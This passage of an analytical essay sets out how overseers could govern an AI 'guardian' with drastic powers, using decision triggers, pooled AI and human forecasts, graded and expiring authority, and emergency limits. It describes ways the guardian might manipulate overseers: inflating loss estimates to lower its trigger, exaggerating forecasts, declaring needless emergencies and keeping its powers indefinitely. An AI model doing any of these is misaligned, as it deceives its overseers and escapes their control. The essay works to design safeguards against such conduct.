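The biggest difference, for both human and AI forecasters, is that the colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again ten days later, but nobody can go back and measure the unmitigated risk of a pandemic that the guardian may have prevented. Overseers can copy the random assignment and the flat fee, but they can pay for accuracy only on evidence they can re-check and questions whose outcomes become known.

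### Setting the trigger

The trigger should depend on what acting costs and what it achieves. Let C be the cost of the guardian's intervention, L the loss from the catastrophe and e the share of the risk that the intervention removes. If the unmitigated risk is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of pL, while acting has an expected loss of C + (1 − e)pL. Acting is better when

p > C / (eL)

Suppose the catastrophe would do ten times as much harm as the intervention, and the intervention would remove 80% of the risk. The trigger probability is then 1/(10 × 0.8) = 0.125, or 12.5%.

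A guardian that can't influence p might try to influence the other figures. If it persuades the overseers that the catastrophe would do 20 times as much harm as acting, the trigger falls to 6.25% without any change in the forecasts. People with no stake in the guardian's authority should therefore estimate C, L and e as well.

For the worst catastrophes, L is so large that the formula seems to justify acting on almost any risk. This is usually because C omits the chance that a guardian with drastic powers will itself cause a disaster just as bad. If that chance is 2%, it adds 0.02L to C, so the trigger can't fall below 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%, however large L becomes.

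### Five forecasts and two answers

Suppose the trigger is 12.5% and the overseers have five forecasts of the unmitigated risk. Three related AI systems forecast 18%, 20% and 19%. The other two forecasts are 4% from a human panel and 5% from a prediction market. The plain average is 13.2%, so the guardian is authorised to act. If the overseers count the three AI systems as one source with a forecast of 19%, the average falls to 9.3%, and the guardian stays idle.

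The decision also depends on how the overseers pool the forecasts. In the log-odds row, they average the logarithms of the odds and convert the result back to a probability, which gives more influence to forecasts close to zero.

| Method | Five separate forecasts | AI systems as one source |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.2% (act) | 9.3% (hold back) |
| Median | 18% (act) | 5% (hold back) |
| Average of log-odds | 11.0% (hold back) | 7.4% (hold back) |

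Anyone who can add a forecaster, or choose the method for combining the forecasts after seeing them, can choose the decision. A fourth AI system that also forecasts 19% would add little information but would raise the plain average to 14.2%. The grouped average would be unchanged.

Counting the AI systems as one source is a simplification. The overseers could instead weight the group by its effective number of forecasters. At an error correlation of 0.5, close to the corrected figure for forecasting models, three systems count as 1.5 forecasters and the pooled estimate is 10.7%. The estimate reaches the trigger only if the systems count as about 2.5 forecasters, which would require a correlation below about 0.11. The studies of AI forecasters don't suggest a correlation that low.

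This reasoning assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and that the panel's errors are unrelated to the market's. The result is fairly sensitive to the first assumption. If the AI systems' typical errors were 22% smaller than those of the panel and the market, they would deserve enough extra weight to bring the estimate back up to the trigger. AI systems may well be that much better on some questions by now. Overseers should set the weights from an earlier test on similar questions, because during an alarm each side will find reasons to think its own forecasters are more accurate.

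### Disagreement and delay

The AI systems' risk estimate is about four times as high as the people's. This difference is the most useful fact about the forecasts, and it is lost when they are reported only as an average of 9.3%. One group may have evidence that the other lacks, or the AI systems may share an error. The overseers could show the panel the AI systems' evidence and run the AI systems again without anything that came from the guardian. If their forecast then drops to 6%, the higher estimate depended on the guardian's claims.

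Suppose the AI systems' estimate of 19% and the people's estimate of 4.5% are equally likely to be right. The average is 11.75%, so without more information the guardian should hold back, at an expected loss of 1.175 on a scale where an intervention counts as a loss of 1. If such a check could first tell the overseers which estimate was right, they would act only when it was the AI systems' estimate, and the expected loss would fall to 0.915. The value of the check is this reduction of 0.26, about a quarter of the loss from intervening itself.

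Waiting is risky because the catastrophe could happen in the meantime. In this example, the check is still worthwhile if less than about a third of the danger falls within the delay. A two-day check of a threat spread over six months is well within that limit. If most of the danger lies in the next 48 hours, the overseers have to act on their current estimate.

### Graded and expiring authority

The decision is so sensitive to the pooling method partly because the guardian has only one, drastic option. In practice it could have several, each with its own trigger. In this invented example, the catastrophe again costs 10:

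| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Trigger if it is the only option | Trigger over the next milder measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the laboratory | 0.05 | 20% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Quarantine it | 0.3 | 50% | 6% | 8.3% |
| Seize it and others like it | 1 | 80% | 12.5% | 23.3% |

The last column is the one to use. Seizure removes only 30 percentage points more of the risk than quarantine and causes 0.7 more loss, so it is worth choosing only when the probability of a threat is above 0.7/(10 × 0.3), or 23.3%. At both 13.2% and 9.3%, quarantine is the best choice. The dispute over how to count the AI systems therefore doesn't affect the decision, and none of the six pooled figures would justify seizure.

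Smaller steps also give the forecaster less reason to exaggerate. In the earlier toy model, a forecaster for whom passing the trigger was worth 0.01 would exaggerate by up to 10 percentage points. If the single trigger were replaced by four steps, each worth a quarter as much and at least five points apart, the forecaster would exaggerate by at most five points.

Each grant of authority should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless a new forecast renews it. Otherwise the guardian keeps its powers until somebody proves that the danger has passed, which is nearly impossible when a threat it prevented looks the same as one that never existed. The renewal should use newly drawn forecasters and evidence from outside the guardian, because the original forecasters would probably repeat any mistake they made. Overseers can lift a quarantine when the guardian's authority expires,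 but they can't undo the destruction of a laboratory. Irreversible measures therefore need a higher trigger and a human decision each time.

### Emergencies

A human panel may need days or weeks, and Team B complained that its twelve weeks were clearly too short. AI systems can answer in minutes, so in a real emergency the overseers may have only AI forecasts, which are the most likely to share an error.

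The AI forecasts alone could be enough to authorise a short holding measure, such as stopping shipments from a laboratory for 48 hours, while anything longer or harder to reverse would require the panel's agreement. The panel could also estimate some risks in advance, such as the risk of a pandemic given an unexplained cluster of 50 cases near a high-security laboratory, so that its estimate is ready if such a cluster appears.

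A guardian with emergency powers has an incentive to declare emergencies too often, so another body should declare them, using its own sensors. Limiting the guardian to, say, three holding measures a year without the panel's approval would make it save them for threats that seem serious. The overseers would need a way to raise the limit in an exceptionally dangerous year.

### When the estimate is too low

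All these precautions make it harder for the guardian to act, even when it should. The single drastic measure discussed earlier has a trigger of 12.5%. If the true risk is 20% and the overseers hold the guardian back because their estimate is 9.3%, the expected loss is 2.0 instead of 1.4. If the true risk is 5% and they let it act by mistake, the expected loss is 1.1 instead of 0.5. Each mistake adds 0.6 because the true risks are equally far from the trigger. But a needless intervention can never add more than 1 to the expected loss, while ignoring a certain catastrophe adds 7. The low trigger already accounts for this difference, so forecasters who also raise their estimates to be safe would count it twice.

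Independent forecasters sometimes miss large threats. In early 1960 American estimators expected the Soviet Union to deploy 250 medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers, but it eventually deployed 709. CIA's history attributes the error more to the assumption that Soviet planners shared American priorities than to a lack of information. Forecasters who all make the same mistaken assumption will agree with one another, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

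A dissenter with a stake in the outcome can still be right. For about thirty years, American Air Force intelligence warned in most estimates that Moscow was seeking decisive superiority, and readers learn little from a warning repeated every year. But in 1966 the Air Force objected, mildly and correctly, that the Soviet Union wanted at least as many missiles and bombers as the United States. Overseers should let any forecaster, or the guardian itself, demand a fresh forecast within a day or two, without giving the objector any power to act. The Senate committee wanted estimates to set out such differences openly, along with the evidence and assumptions behind them.

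A low estimate should restrict only the guardian's actions. An estimate of 9.3% still gives police and health services plenty of reason to investigate, and they need the figure as much as the overseers do.

Over the years, the overseers will also learn more from wrongly holding the guardian back than from wrongly releasing it. A visible catastrophe may follow the first mistake, but after the second nothing happens and the guardian appears to have succeeded. Each visible failure will create pressure to lower the trigger, with no matching pressure to raise it again. Something similar followed the low missile estimates of the 1960s, which according to CIA's history contributed to the alarm of the following decade. Overseers could resist this pressure by changing the trigger only at fixed reviews, and only when new evidence changes C, L or e.
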